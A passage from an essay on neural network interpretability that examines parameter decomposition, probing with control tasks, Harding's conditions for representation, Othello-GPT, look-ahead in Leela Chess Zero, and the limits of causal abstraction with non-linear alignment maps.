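In all of these studies, the researchers were looking for a particular fact or rule. Parameter decomposition instead starts from the weights and tries to split them into the separate mechanisms that the network uses. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) say that the parts must add up to the original weights, that the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and that each should be simple. They suggest that if a network used a single mechanism to store the fact that the sky is blue, that mechanism would be one part, even if it ran through several layers. Removing that part should affect only the inputs for which the network uses the fact.

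Their first method estimated each part's importance and kept a fixed number of the top ones. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced this with a procedure that tests whether the network can do without a part:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … For an input x, each part computes the dot product v · x and adds that multiple of u to the output.
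2. Train a helper to give each part an importance g between 0 and 1 for each input.
3. Multiply each part by a random number between its g and 1. A part with g = 1 stays whole, while a part with g = 0 can shrink by any amount.
4. Adjust the parts and the helper so that the network's output hardly changes, while penalising high values of g.

We can carry out the first step by hand for the small network. Its first-layer weights are the sum of two parts. One computes x₁ − x₂ and sends it to h₁ and, with the sign reversed, to h₂. The other does the same with x₃ − x₄ for h₃ and h₄. These are the two difference detectors, so the method groups h₁ with h₂ without our having to decide that they belong together. Other splits also add up to the right weights. For example, one part could compute the sum of the two differences, and the other could compute one difference minus the other. But an input with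 only one unequal pair would then need both parts instead of one, which the penalty in step 4 discourages.

Step 3 matters because removing all the doubtful parts together can mislead us. For the input (1,0,1,0), removing either detector alone gives y = 0.01 and the wrong verdict, but removing both gives y = 0, and the network correctly reports a match. If we only removed both, we could conclude that the network needs neither detector for this input.

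Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) justify this requirement with a more extreme example in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Suppose we invent a separate part for every training input, each chosen to give the right output by itself, and add one last part to make the total come out right. The parts sum to the original weights and only one is active at a time, but they form a lookup table that has nothing to do with how the network works. This decomposition fails once the other parts are partly switched on, because they interfere. The requirement therefore rules out lookup tables as decompositions, much as Davies's common factors rule them out as tacit knowledge.

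Their new method, VPD, searches for the most damaging combination of removals instead of using random ones. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights and found about 10,000 active parts, of which the model needed around 205 at each word position. Many have recognisable roles. One responds to words such as "there" and "it" that often come before "is", and several respond to the first character of an emoticon.

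To test their understanding, Bushnaq and colleagues changed the output of one of the emoticon parts to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but ordinary training on 947 examples had the same effect with fewer side effects, and they say they picked a favourable case.

### Whether the parts are common factors

Some of these parts come close to what Davies asked for. They serve many inputs of one kind, and removing them has fairly specific effects. In one test, the model had to close an angle bracket and gave the right symbol a probability of 0.547. Removing two parts together lowered this to 0.046 and moved the model towards other closing symbols.

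Six parts in a single matrix respond to the start of an emoticon, and no one has yet shown that they form one mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues have a procedure for grouping parts but rarely used it. They also noticed signs that some parts did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input pointed along the part's direction or against it. The number of parts can also depend on the settings. In a toy network that computed 100 functions with 50 units, the first method split the output weights into 100 mechanisms, while the stochastic method found one large mechanism. Its developers think the first method was wrong because of a badly chosen setting, but their own method also produced about 100 parts when they set the penalty on importance too high.

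The claim that the other parts are unimportant has even weaker support. The 2026 paper measures how far the model's predictions move when an adversary removes supposedly unimportant parts. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the divergence was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2, and the predictions were useless. The paper argues that complete robustness isn't desirable, because an adversary can add up tiny effects that would never matter in practice. That seems fair, but the paper leaves open how much robustness is enough, and without a threshold it is hard to say when a set of parts explains an output.

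In the small network, the verdicts on equal pairs also depend on a detector staying inactive, which a method that measures importance by removing components can't detect. At best, the method can identify the common factor for unequal pairs, but not its role in recognising equal ones.

The method may also be hard to scale up. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to single matrices in larger models. They then showed a language model five examples, four of which activated the same part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. With VPD's parts, the language model succeeded 20% of the time for Gemma-2-2B and 22% for Qwen-3-8B. With parts from their own method, ASPD, it succeeded 62% and 57% of the time.

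ASPD gets these results by splitting the activations and the weights together, so that each part of the weights switches on with one feature of the activations. In GPT-2 small, this found parts that respond to repeated names. These parts help the model complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and they work for names in general, so they are good candidates for common factors. Removing one pair of parts largely stopped an attention head from focusing on the repeated name.

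ASPD drops the requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination, because Cao and colleagues found that including it gave mixed or negative results on their tests. Parts score well on those tests if they respond to similar examples and rarely overlap, and a method that split one general mechanism into many narrow pieces could do well on both. Their edits also had wide side effects. On Qwen-3-8B, removing selected parts was 6.7 times as well targeted as removing random ones, but the intended feature still changed only about 5% as much as the others.

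Cao and colleagues observe that a weight matrix usually has many possible decompositions, and that the weights alone don't determine which one the model uses. If so, studying the weights more closely won't settle what they represent. We need to know what information passes through them, and the content we assign to any part of the weights will depend on the content of the activations it reads and writes.

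## Testing whether an activation has content

Activations are easier to test than weights, because they change from input to input and a researcher can check whether they change in step with the property they supposedly represent. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), gives three conditions for saying that a network's activations represent a property of its inputs:

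1. Information: across the inputs of a task, the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activation on some input to misrepresent the property.

Most philosophers of mind would recognise these conditions, which Harding offers as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition. Harding adds an experiment for each condition.

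### Information, and who does the work

To test whether activations carry information about a property, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations alone. They run the network on many inputs, record the activations at some layer, and label each input with the property's true value, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Then they train the probe to predict the labels and test it on inputs not used in training.

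The quantity they are after is the mutual information between the property Z and the activations h:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is our uncertainty about the property before we look at the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so a successful probe puts a lower bound on the information in the activations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that Dretske had a stricter notion, on which a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. Mutual information is an average over inputs, so activations can carry it and still mislead on a particular input.

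If all sixteen inputs to the small network are equally likely, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether the first pair is equal. Knowing h₁ and h₂ removes the whole bit, while knowing h₁ alone removes only about 0.31 of it. But knowing the raw inputs x₁ and x₂ also removes the whole bit, and the network has not yet compared them. A probe with a hidden layer could do the network's subtractions itself and score 100% on the raw inputs, so a high score may reflect computation in the probe rather than in the network. A linear probe, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold, could classify at most three of the four possible pairs correctly from x₁ and x₂, but all four from h₁ and h₂.

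Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this problem. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for each word's part of speech, using 45 categories. They also made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random category, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. No rule of grammar predicts these labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

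| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe could memorise almost anything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The ranking of ELMo's layers also depended on the measure, since linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

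The selectivity measured by control tasks is useful for comparing how easily different probes can memorise, but it doesn't measure how much information a network has. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other results suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that activations can't encode random labels. It does so rightly, because a word's random label depends only on which word it is, and activations usually carry the word's identity, so in terms of mutual information they carry the random label too.

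Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents them as the baseline for probing, and recent experiments adapt them to whatever shortcut a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the right answer when researchers copy them into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes beat the control probes in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

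### Use, and how to erase something

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is available. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but that is no reason to think the pond represents the word.

The strength of a signal doesn't settle whether an activation has content either. In *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a network learned to report two properties of its input, one easy and one hard, and reported both perfectly on new inputs. The easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard one only around 5%. A researcher who looked for the largest patterns in the activations could easily miss the hard property. Lampinen and colleagues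 accept a pattern of activity as a representation if we can reliably decode its content and if changing the pattern changes behaviour as we would expect from that content.

Harding's test for use is similar but more exact. The researcher changes the activation so that it carries less information about the property but the same information about everything else. If the network uses the information about the property, its output should get worse in a way that fits that property. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. Erasing the information about whether the subject is singular should move both figures towards 50%. If the model switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the edit has affected tense but not number.

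We don't know in advance how later layers read an activation, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. An edit counts as erasing a property only if it lowers the confidence of every plausible, successful probe for that property, and it counts as leaving other properties intact only if the predictions of their probes don't change. Researchers can't train every such probe, so in practice they train several and compare the edit with random edits of the same size. Evidence of use therefore comes in degrees.

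In the small network, the information h₁ and h₂ carry about which number is larger clearly fails the test. Exchanging their values reverses this information but changes none of the sixteen verdicts, because, as we already know, the second layer ignores it. Setting both units to 0 replaces the information about sameness instead of erasing it, because the network produces those same values for an equal pair. That is why only the inputs with an unequal first pair went wrong when we disabled the detector. A better way to erase the information is to copy in the two values from a run on a randomly chosen input. The values then carry no information about the current input, and on average the network gets half its verdicts wrong, whichever kind of pair it receives.

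Researchers call this kind of copying "activation patching". They can also choose the other input deliberately. If we copy h₁ and h₂ from a run on (1,1,1,0) into a run on (1,0,1,0), the network should give the correct verdict for (1,1,1,0), and it does. This is a stronger test than erasing because we predict a particular new answer, not just a worse one.

### Errors made by experimenters and by networks

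The same patch produces an error similar to the one we caused earlier by overwriting h₃. The correct answer for (1,0,1,0) is "match", but setting h₁ and h₂ to their values for an equal pair changes y from −1.98 to 0.01, so the network classifies the input as a mismatch. Geiger and colleagues rely on this kind of intervention to argue that the example meets Harding's third condition.

But we caused the error ourselves. If such an error is enough to meet the third condition, that condition adds almost nothing to the second, because anyone can overwrite a state that a network uses with the value for some other input. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the third condition redundant for deciding when a language model has beliefs.

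Requiring natural errors seems too strict, although it would give the condition more force. The small network's detectors never make an error, since h₁ + h₂ is zero exactly when the two numbers are equal. Even with (200,0,1,0), the detectors are right and the mistake comes later. Under this requirement, we would have to conclude that the detectors don't represent sameness because they are too reliable, and that less reliable detectors might represent it.

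Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops Harding's condition that misrepresentation explain failure, arguing that it needn't. A map of Toronto that gets only the highways right will serve a driver who uses only highways, while someone who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably go astray. Yetman requires that a state carry information about something, that the system be able to exploit that information, that doing so enable robust behaviour related to that thing, and that the state play a causal role in the behaviour.

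These cases show that accuracy and success don't always occur together, but they don't show that something could be a representation without being able to be wrong. When we call the rest of the map incorrect, we already assume that the streets would have to be a certain way for it to be correct.

Yetman's better objection is that Harding ties each representation to one task. A map of Toronto should help explain trips between any two points in the city, and we would learn less if we had to treat it as a separate representation for each trip. Still, a researcher can only test one task at a time, so it seems sensible to keep Harding's experiments and treat success on several tasks as evidence for a representation that isn't tied to any one of them.

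Harding's measurement for the third condition uses mistakes that the model makes on its own. In one imagined example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. She edits the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun, leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, and checks whether BERT now rates the sentence as more acceptable. If it does, the original activation misrepresented the word.

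An error introduced by an experimenter is enough to show what it would mean for a state to be wrong, because it shows how later layers respond when the state doesn't fit the input. Natural failures are a better test of whether the content explains anything, since the researcher doesn't choose where they occur. A network can also fail while its internal states are right, as the small network does with (200,0,1,0), and only a test like Harding's would distinguish such failures from those in which the states are wrong.

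### A board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game played on a board of 64 squares. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own turns the trapped discs over. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves such as "E3" and "D6". They didn't give it the rules, the colours of the discs or the layout of the board.

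After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all games.

They then trained a probe for each square to predict whether it was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, not much better than their error rate of about 27% on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, but still about 26% of the time on the random network. The high error on the random network shows that these more powerful probes couldn't compute the board on their own.

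Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes do work if they predict whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than its colour. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for colour. A disc is black if it belongs to the current player on black's turn, or to the opponent on white's turn. To get the colour, a probe therefore has to compare whose disc it is with whose turn it is, which is the comparison that a linear probe can't make from x₁ and x₂. The non-linear probes in the first study could make this comparison.

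Li and colleagues tested for use by editing the activations until the probe's output was a board with one disc changed. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. For altered boards that no legal game can reach, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is especially persuasive because the network can't have learned the legal moves for such a board from any game in its training data.

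Nanda and colleagues did equally well by adding a single direction, taken from the linear probe, to the activations at each layer:

| Change to the board | Errors with no edit | Edit using the non-linear probe | Adding one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a disc over | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

These edits made the network predict the right moves for a different board, whereas a clumsy edit would only have damaged its predictions. They must also have left most of the information about other squares intact, or the network would have made mistakes elsewhere. So the evidence for Harding's first two conditions is very strong.

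The third condition has weaker support because the experimenters caused all these errors. To test natural errors, researchers could take illegal moves that the network predicts without any edit, check whether the probes decode an incorrect board just before each move, and edit the activations to correct that board. The version that Li and colleagues trained on championship games would provide many cases, since 5.17% of its top predictions were illegal.

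In one case they describe, the network's next layer turned an edited disc back to its original colour, so they had to repeat the edit at later layers. The later layers also had access to unedited activations from earlier moves and could have worked out the disc's colour again from those. The reversal therefore doesn't show that the network was correcting its own mistake, which would be a reason to call the edited state an error.

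The board doesn't explain everything Othello-GPT does. Nanda and colleagues checked whether a fully correct board or a fully correct set of legal moves appeared in an earlier layer. From about the middle of the game, the moves often came first. They suggest that the network has a shortcut for later positions, which have fewer empty squares, more of them legal moves. Yet editing the board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network apparently uses the board there too.

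Later studies have mostly supported the original finding. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the work with seven families of models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and claims more direct evidence. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that linear board states appear even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. It describes the model as first updating the board and then computing the legal moves. This is a fair summary of the early game but too simple for the end of the game.

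### Future moves in a chess network

A network can hardly predict legal Othello moves without keeping track of the board, but it might choose good chess moves without representing what will happen later. It could apply rules of thumb to the current position, and training would have kept the rules that led to good outcomes. Those outcomes would then have shaped the network's weights without being represented in its activations, so its foresight would be purely tacit.

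Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this on Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The engine normally combines a network with a search through possible continuations, but they used only the network, which takes a position and assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass. Without the search, it still reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

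They started with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning first move. They removed those that a weaker version of the network could solve, to find positions where look-ahead was likely, and those that Leela got wrong, which left 22,500. In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so if Leela looks ahead, the activations for h4 ought to matter when it chooses the knight move.

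To test whether Leela uses the information, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched activations from the changed position into a run on the original position, one square at a time. Patching the third move's target square in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the squares they expected to matter, patching the most sensitive square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% to about 37%.

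One attention head often seemed to pass information from the third move's target square back to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting that connection to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by over 1.5. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

To test whether the activations carry information about the third move, they trained a probe to predict that move's target square from the activations and the first move's target square. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a randomly initialised copy of the network.

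This is good evidence that future moves are explicit in Leela's activations, at least in difficult tactical positions. The patching results alone could also mean that the activations for h4 only mark it as an important square, but a further experiment makes this less likely. Leela has attention heads whose patterns resemble the moves of particular pieces. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of a square where a rook was about to land, the log odds usually fell sharply, but blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The information therefore seems to concern what that piece could do from that square. A stricter test would be to write a different third move into the activations and check whether Leela chose a first move to suit it.

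The same heads are relevant to the knight's move, which the Google DeepMind researcher thought a network might know only tacitly. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads that attend to squares a knight's move away, 27 that do the same for bishops and 29 for rooks. Knowledge of how the pieces move seems to be spread over many fixed circuits, roughly as the researcher supposed, while the moves these circuits help to evaluate are explicit. The network didn't have to learn all of this knowledge, though, because its designers included in each square's encoding a list of the squares that some piece could reach from it.

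These experiments left out the puzzles that Leela failed, so they can't show whether its natural mistakes come from representing the wrong future moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated them on "forgotten" puzzles, which the network ultimately gets wrong. It argues that learned preferences for certain moves can override look-ahead even when look-ahead operates normally. If so, the network fails in these cases even though its state for the future move is right, so not every wrong move should count as a misrepresentation.

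Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and that it processes more than one line of play. This look-ahead varies a good deal with the position.

Jenner and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Pal and colleagues partly decoded later words from a language model's activations at earlier ones. That result meets the first condition but not the second. A model that has processed "The Eiffel Tower is" may carry information about "Paris" just because the context makes it likely, without using it to choose the next word. To show planning, a researcher would have to change the later word in the activations and find that the words leading up to it also changed.

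### Why the tests don't carry over to weights

Harding notes that a single activation, taken alone, carries no mutual information about anything, because a quantity that never varies can't reduce uncertainty about one that does. Only the whole pattern of activations across many inputs can carry it. The same reasoning applies to a trained network's weights W, which don't vary with the input, so

I(Z; W) = H(Z) − H(Z | W) = 0

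for any property Z of the input.

We could make the weights vary by training many networks in different environments. A probe might then detect from a network's weights whether dogs barked in its training data, which would fit Shea's idea that weights record how the environment was. But only someone comparing networks could use this information, because no single network can use the difference between its own weights and another's. The method also fails for the rule about sameness. That rule holds in every environment, so H(Z) is zero and the weights have no uncertainty to reduce.

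The test for use becomes too easy to pass. Changing almost any working weight changes some output, but without information to erase, this shows only that the weight has an effect, not that it represents anything.

Misrepresentation is the hardest condition to adapt to weights. Harding's test needs a true value of the property for each input, so that a researcher can move the activation towards it. When we changed the weight from x₂ to h₁ to −0.5, the network gave wrong outputs for all four inputs that begin with (1,1). Restoring the weight would correct these errors, but that wouldn't show that the altered weight misrepresented anything, just as fixing a slow clock by replacing a worn gear doesn't show that the gear did. To say that the altered weight was false and not merely faulty, we would first need to know what it was supposed to represent.

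The activations on either side of the weights do meet the conditions, so we can say that h₁ and h₂ represent whether the first pair is equal. We can then describe the weights as carrying out the step from two values to a state that represents whether they are equal. If we accept Dretske's condition that tacit content must link states with content of their own, we can also credit the weights with the rule behind that step. Harding's experiments can establish that the linked states have content, but not whether we should accept Dretske's condition.

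## Limiting the mapping between network and algorithm

When we copied h₁ and h₂ from one run of the small network into another, we had already decided that those two units stand for the sameness of the first pair. In a trained network, researchers have to search for such a correspondence. If they accept any correspondence that gives the right results, they can find one for almost any algorithm. The trivialisation argument about fixed circuits then applies even to claims backed by interventions.

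### Rocks, walls and separate parts

Philosophers discussed this problem long before researchers began studying the internals of neural networks. Hilary Putnam proposed in 1967 that a physical system implements a program if we can map its states to the program's states so that the physical changes match the program's steps. As Geiger and colleagues recount, Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) later argued that almost anything meets this condition. Searle's example was a wall that runs a word processor. For a simpler example, suppose a program passes through the states A, B, A, B, and a rock warming in the sun passes through four different temperatures. If we map the first and third temperatures to A and the other two to B, the rock implements the program by Putnam's 1967 definition.

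Chalmers replied in 1996 that the rock's mapping covers only what actually happened, whereas a program also determines what would have happened from other starting states. He also required that a program's state have several components, that each component correspond to its own part of the physical system, and that the causal relations among those parts mirror the program's. A rock's temperature is a single quantity, so it has no separate parts to match to the components.

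### Matching interventions

Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's demand exact. For the small network and the three-step method, it works like this:

1. Write the algorithm as a list of variables with a rule for computing each one. B₁ is 1 if the first pair is equal and 0 if not, B₂ does the same for the second pair, and C is 1 ("match") if B₁ = B₂.
2. Treat the network in the same way, with each unit as a variable.
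3. Give each of the algorithm's variables its own group of units, with no overlaps, and a function that turns the group's values into the variable's value. B₁ gets h₁ and h₂, and is 1 when they are equal. B₂ gets h₃ and h₄. C gets y, and is 1 when y is zero or less. The second hidden layer can stay unassigned.
4. Check that every intervention on the network has the effect that the corresponding intervention has on the algorithm.

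In symbols, step 4 requires

τ(Run(N after i)) = Run(A after ω(i))

where N is the network, A is the algorithm, τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω translates an intervention i on the network into one on the algorithm. Our earlier patch from (1,1,1,0) into (1,0,1,0) passes this check. It made the network report "no match", and setting B₁ to 1 in the algorithm while B₂ stays at 0 gives the same verdict.

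The copied values have to come from real runs on 0s and 1s. If we set h₁ to 200 instead, the network would output "mismatch" where the algorithm outputs "match". In larger networks, researchers test a sample of swaps and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's.

Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own unit. Suppose a network encodes two quantities, p and q, in two units with activations u = p + q and v = p − q. Both quantities can be recovered, since p = (u + v)/2 and q = (u − v)/2. The function from (u, v) to (p, q) is an alignment map, a reversible function that translates a layer's activations into new coordinates. To change p from 1 to 0 while leaving q at 1, a researcher translates the activations (2, 0) into p = 1 and q = 1, sets p to 0, and translates back to get (1, −1).

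Researchers usually find the map with distributed alignment search. They freeze the network, choose which new coordinates will hold each variable, and train the map until swapping those coordinates between runs produces the algorithm's outputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the standard linear version as rotating the activations, swapping a part and rotating back. In 2024, Geiger and colleagues used this version on a network that had learned to match pairs. They found a rotation that revealed the three-step method, which no grouping of single units did.

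### Two steps read into one

Geiger and colleagues also describe a circuit that raises the question of whether every reversible map should count. Of its two inner variables, D₁ is 1 if the first pair is equal, and D₂ is 1 if the two pairs match. The circuit computes D₂ from all four inputs in one step. The output copies D₂, and nothing uses D₁.

We can re-describe this circuit as the two-step one by letting B₁ = D₁ and letting B₂ be 1 when D₁ = D₂. The second definition works because D₂ already registers whether the pairs agree, so comparing it with the first pair's result recovers the second pair's. For the input (1,0,1,0):

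| Change | D₁ | D₂ | B₁ | B₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | match |
| Overwrite D₁ with 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | match |
| Set B₁ to 1, leaving B₂ alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no match |

Overwriting D₁ does not change the output. To set B₁ to 1, we must also change how the circuit computes D₂, so that it compares only the third and fourth inputs. Geiger and colleagues give this change for setting B₁ to 0, which must be a slip, because D₂ would then have to compute whether the third and fourth inputs differ. With such changes, every intervention on the two-step algorithm has a counterpart in the one-step circuit.

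Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that the one-step circuit therefore implements the two-step algorithm, though they recognise many people will feel it doesn't. They also think the re-described circuit meets Harding's three conditions for representing sameness. But they can't point to any set of activations as the vehicle of that representation, only to operations that would put the circuit into the right condition.

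There is a good reason for the contrary feeling. We can get the same result by pausing the circuit, translating D₁ and D₂ into B₁ and B₂, overwriting B₁ and translating back. The translation back has to compute D₂ by checking whether B₁ equals B₂, and that check is the algorithm's last step. The small network performs this check in its second layer and output unit, whereas in the one-step circuit the alignment map performs it.

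### Any algorithm for the task

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that an unrestricted map can always do this work. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list never ends. This holds for strings of text and for digital images.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
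- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would lead to it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

Given these conditions, any algorithm that solves the task is a causal abstraction of the network under some alignment map. This holds as long as the swapped values come from actual runs, including runs that already contain such swaps.

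A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a network solves the pair-matching task and has a layer whose activations differ for all sixteen inputs. We number the inputs and let the map translate the activation for input i into the code (i, i). The first coordinate will hold B₁, and the second is the spare. Copying the first coordinate from a run on a different input j into a run on input i gives the mixed code (j, i). No ordinary run produces a mixed code, so we can let the map translate it back into any unused activation that the later layers turn into the answer we want, which is whether the first pair of j agrees with the second pair of i. Once we do this for all 240 mixed codes, the network passes every test. It already passes the sixteen tests that swap an input with itself, because those swaps change nothing.

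The same method works for a different algorithm. Suppose the variable is whether the first three inputs contain an even number of 1s, and the last step takes the fourth input into account. If we copy this variable from (1,1,0,0) into a run on (1,0,1,0), the new algorithm gives "match", while the three-step algorithm would give "no match". To get the new result, we only have to translate that mixed code back into a different activation, without changing the network.

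When the list of inputs is infinite, the proof requires enough unused activations for every input. Continuity provides them, because if an activation leads clearly to some answer, all activations close enough to it lead to the same answer. There are uncountably many of these nearby activations, which is more than the number of inputs on an infinite list.

The theorem doesn't cover our hand-built network, because it loses information. Its first layer has the same activations for (0,0,0,0) and (0,0,1,1), although the first three inputs contain an even number of 1s in one case and an odd number in the other. No map from these activations can distinguish the two cases, so we can still rule out the algorithm that counts the 1s in the first three inputs. Causal abstraction can therefore exclude algorithms that need information the network has lost. This may not help much with language models, because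 Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly lose no information, if we ignore rounding.

### Finding algorithms in random networks

The proof shows only that a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues trained several maps. In their version of the pair-matching task, each object is a list of four numbers, and a network with three hidden layers of sixteen units learns to solve it with over 99% accuracy. They compared three kinds of alignment map: one that left the units as they were, a linear one, and a non-linear one that was a reversible neural network.

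With linear maps, the three-step method fitted the early layers much better than the third, which would normally suggest where the network holds its comparisons. With non-linear maps, the fit was almost perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also achieved a fit of over 80% on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

Every kind of map scored about 50% on one algorithm, which stores the first object itself and computes the answer from that. The trained network seems to keep the necessary information, since no two of 1,280,000 inputs produced the same activations. But the non-linear map scored at most 55% even on its training data. When Sutter and colleagues trained it on only 1,000 examples, it scored above 99% on those. This looks like memorisation, which the proof allows.

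The language-model experiments used indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The models were from the Pythia family and had 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two largest learned the task, but randomly initialised models of every size reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy when the maps were non-linear.

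Strictly speaking, the algorithm isn't an abstraction of those random models. Swapping an activation with itself changes nothing, so a model that gets a sentence wrong will still get it wrong, whereas the algorithm gets it right. That is why the theorem assumes that the network solves the task. The result with random models still shows that a perfect score on swaps can come entirely from the map. Checking the unedited network's accuracy is an easy first safeguard, but it doesn't solve the problem raised by the theorem, which applies to networks that succeed at the task.

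### Choosing which maps to allow

The obvious restriction is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers already do. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, uses a linear map to study how a Llama model adds numbers. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) keeps its map linear partly because of Sutter and colleagues' findings. The restriction excludes the re-description of the one-step circuit, since whether D₁ equals D₂ isn't a weighted sum of the two.

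The best evidence for it comes from networks whose algorithm we know. Sutter and colleagues used a task with three pairs of objects, where the answer is yes if the first and second pairs are both equal or the second and third pairs are both equal. One algorithm (And-Or-And) computes those two conditions and checks whether either holds. Another (And-Or) checks whether the second pair is equal and whether at least one of the others is. They trained some networks to hold the variables of one algorithm in the second layer, and some to hold those of the other. In that layer, the maps scored roughly as follows:

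| Algorithm the network learned | Map | Score for And-Or-And | Score for And-Or |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | Linear | 1 | 0.75 |
| And-Or | Linear | 0.65 | 1 |
| Either one | Non-linear | 1 | 1 |

Swaps that never affected the network's output would score about 0.5, because the right answer changed in only half of the tests. So the scores identified the right algorithm both times with linear maps, but didn't distinguish between the two algorithms with non-linear maps.

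Training forced these networks to hold their variables in fixed groups of units, but other networks may store theirs less neatly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols, in which the direction of an activation stores the symbol and its size stores the position. A search limited to linear maps could miss variables like these. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model, but researchers who only look for linear variables are unlikely to find other kinds. Linear maps aren't entirely reliable either, because in Sutter and colleagues' experiments they sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task.

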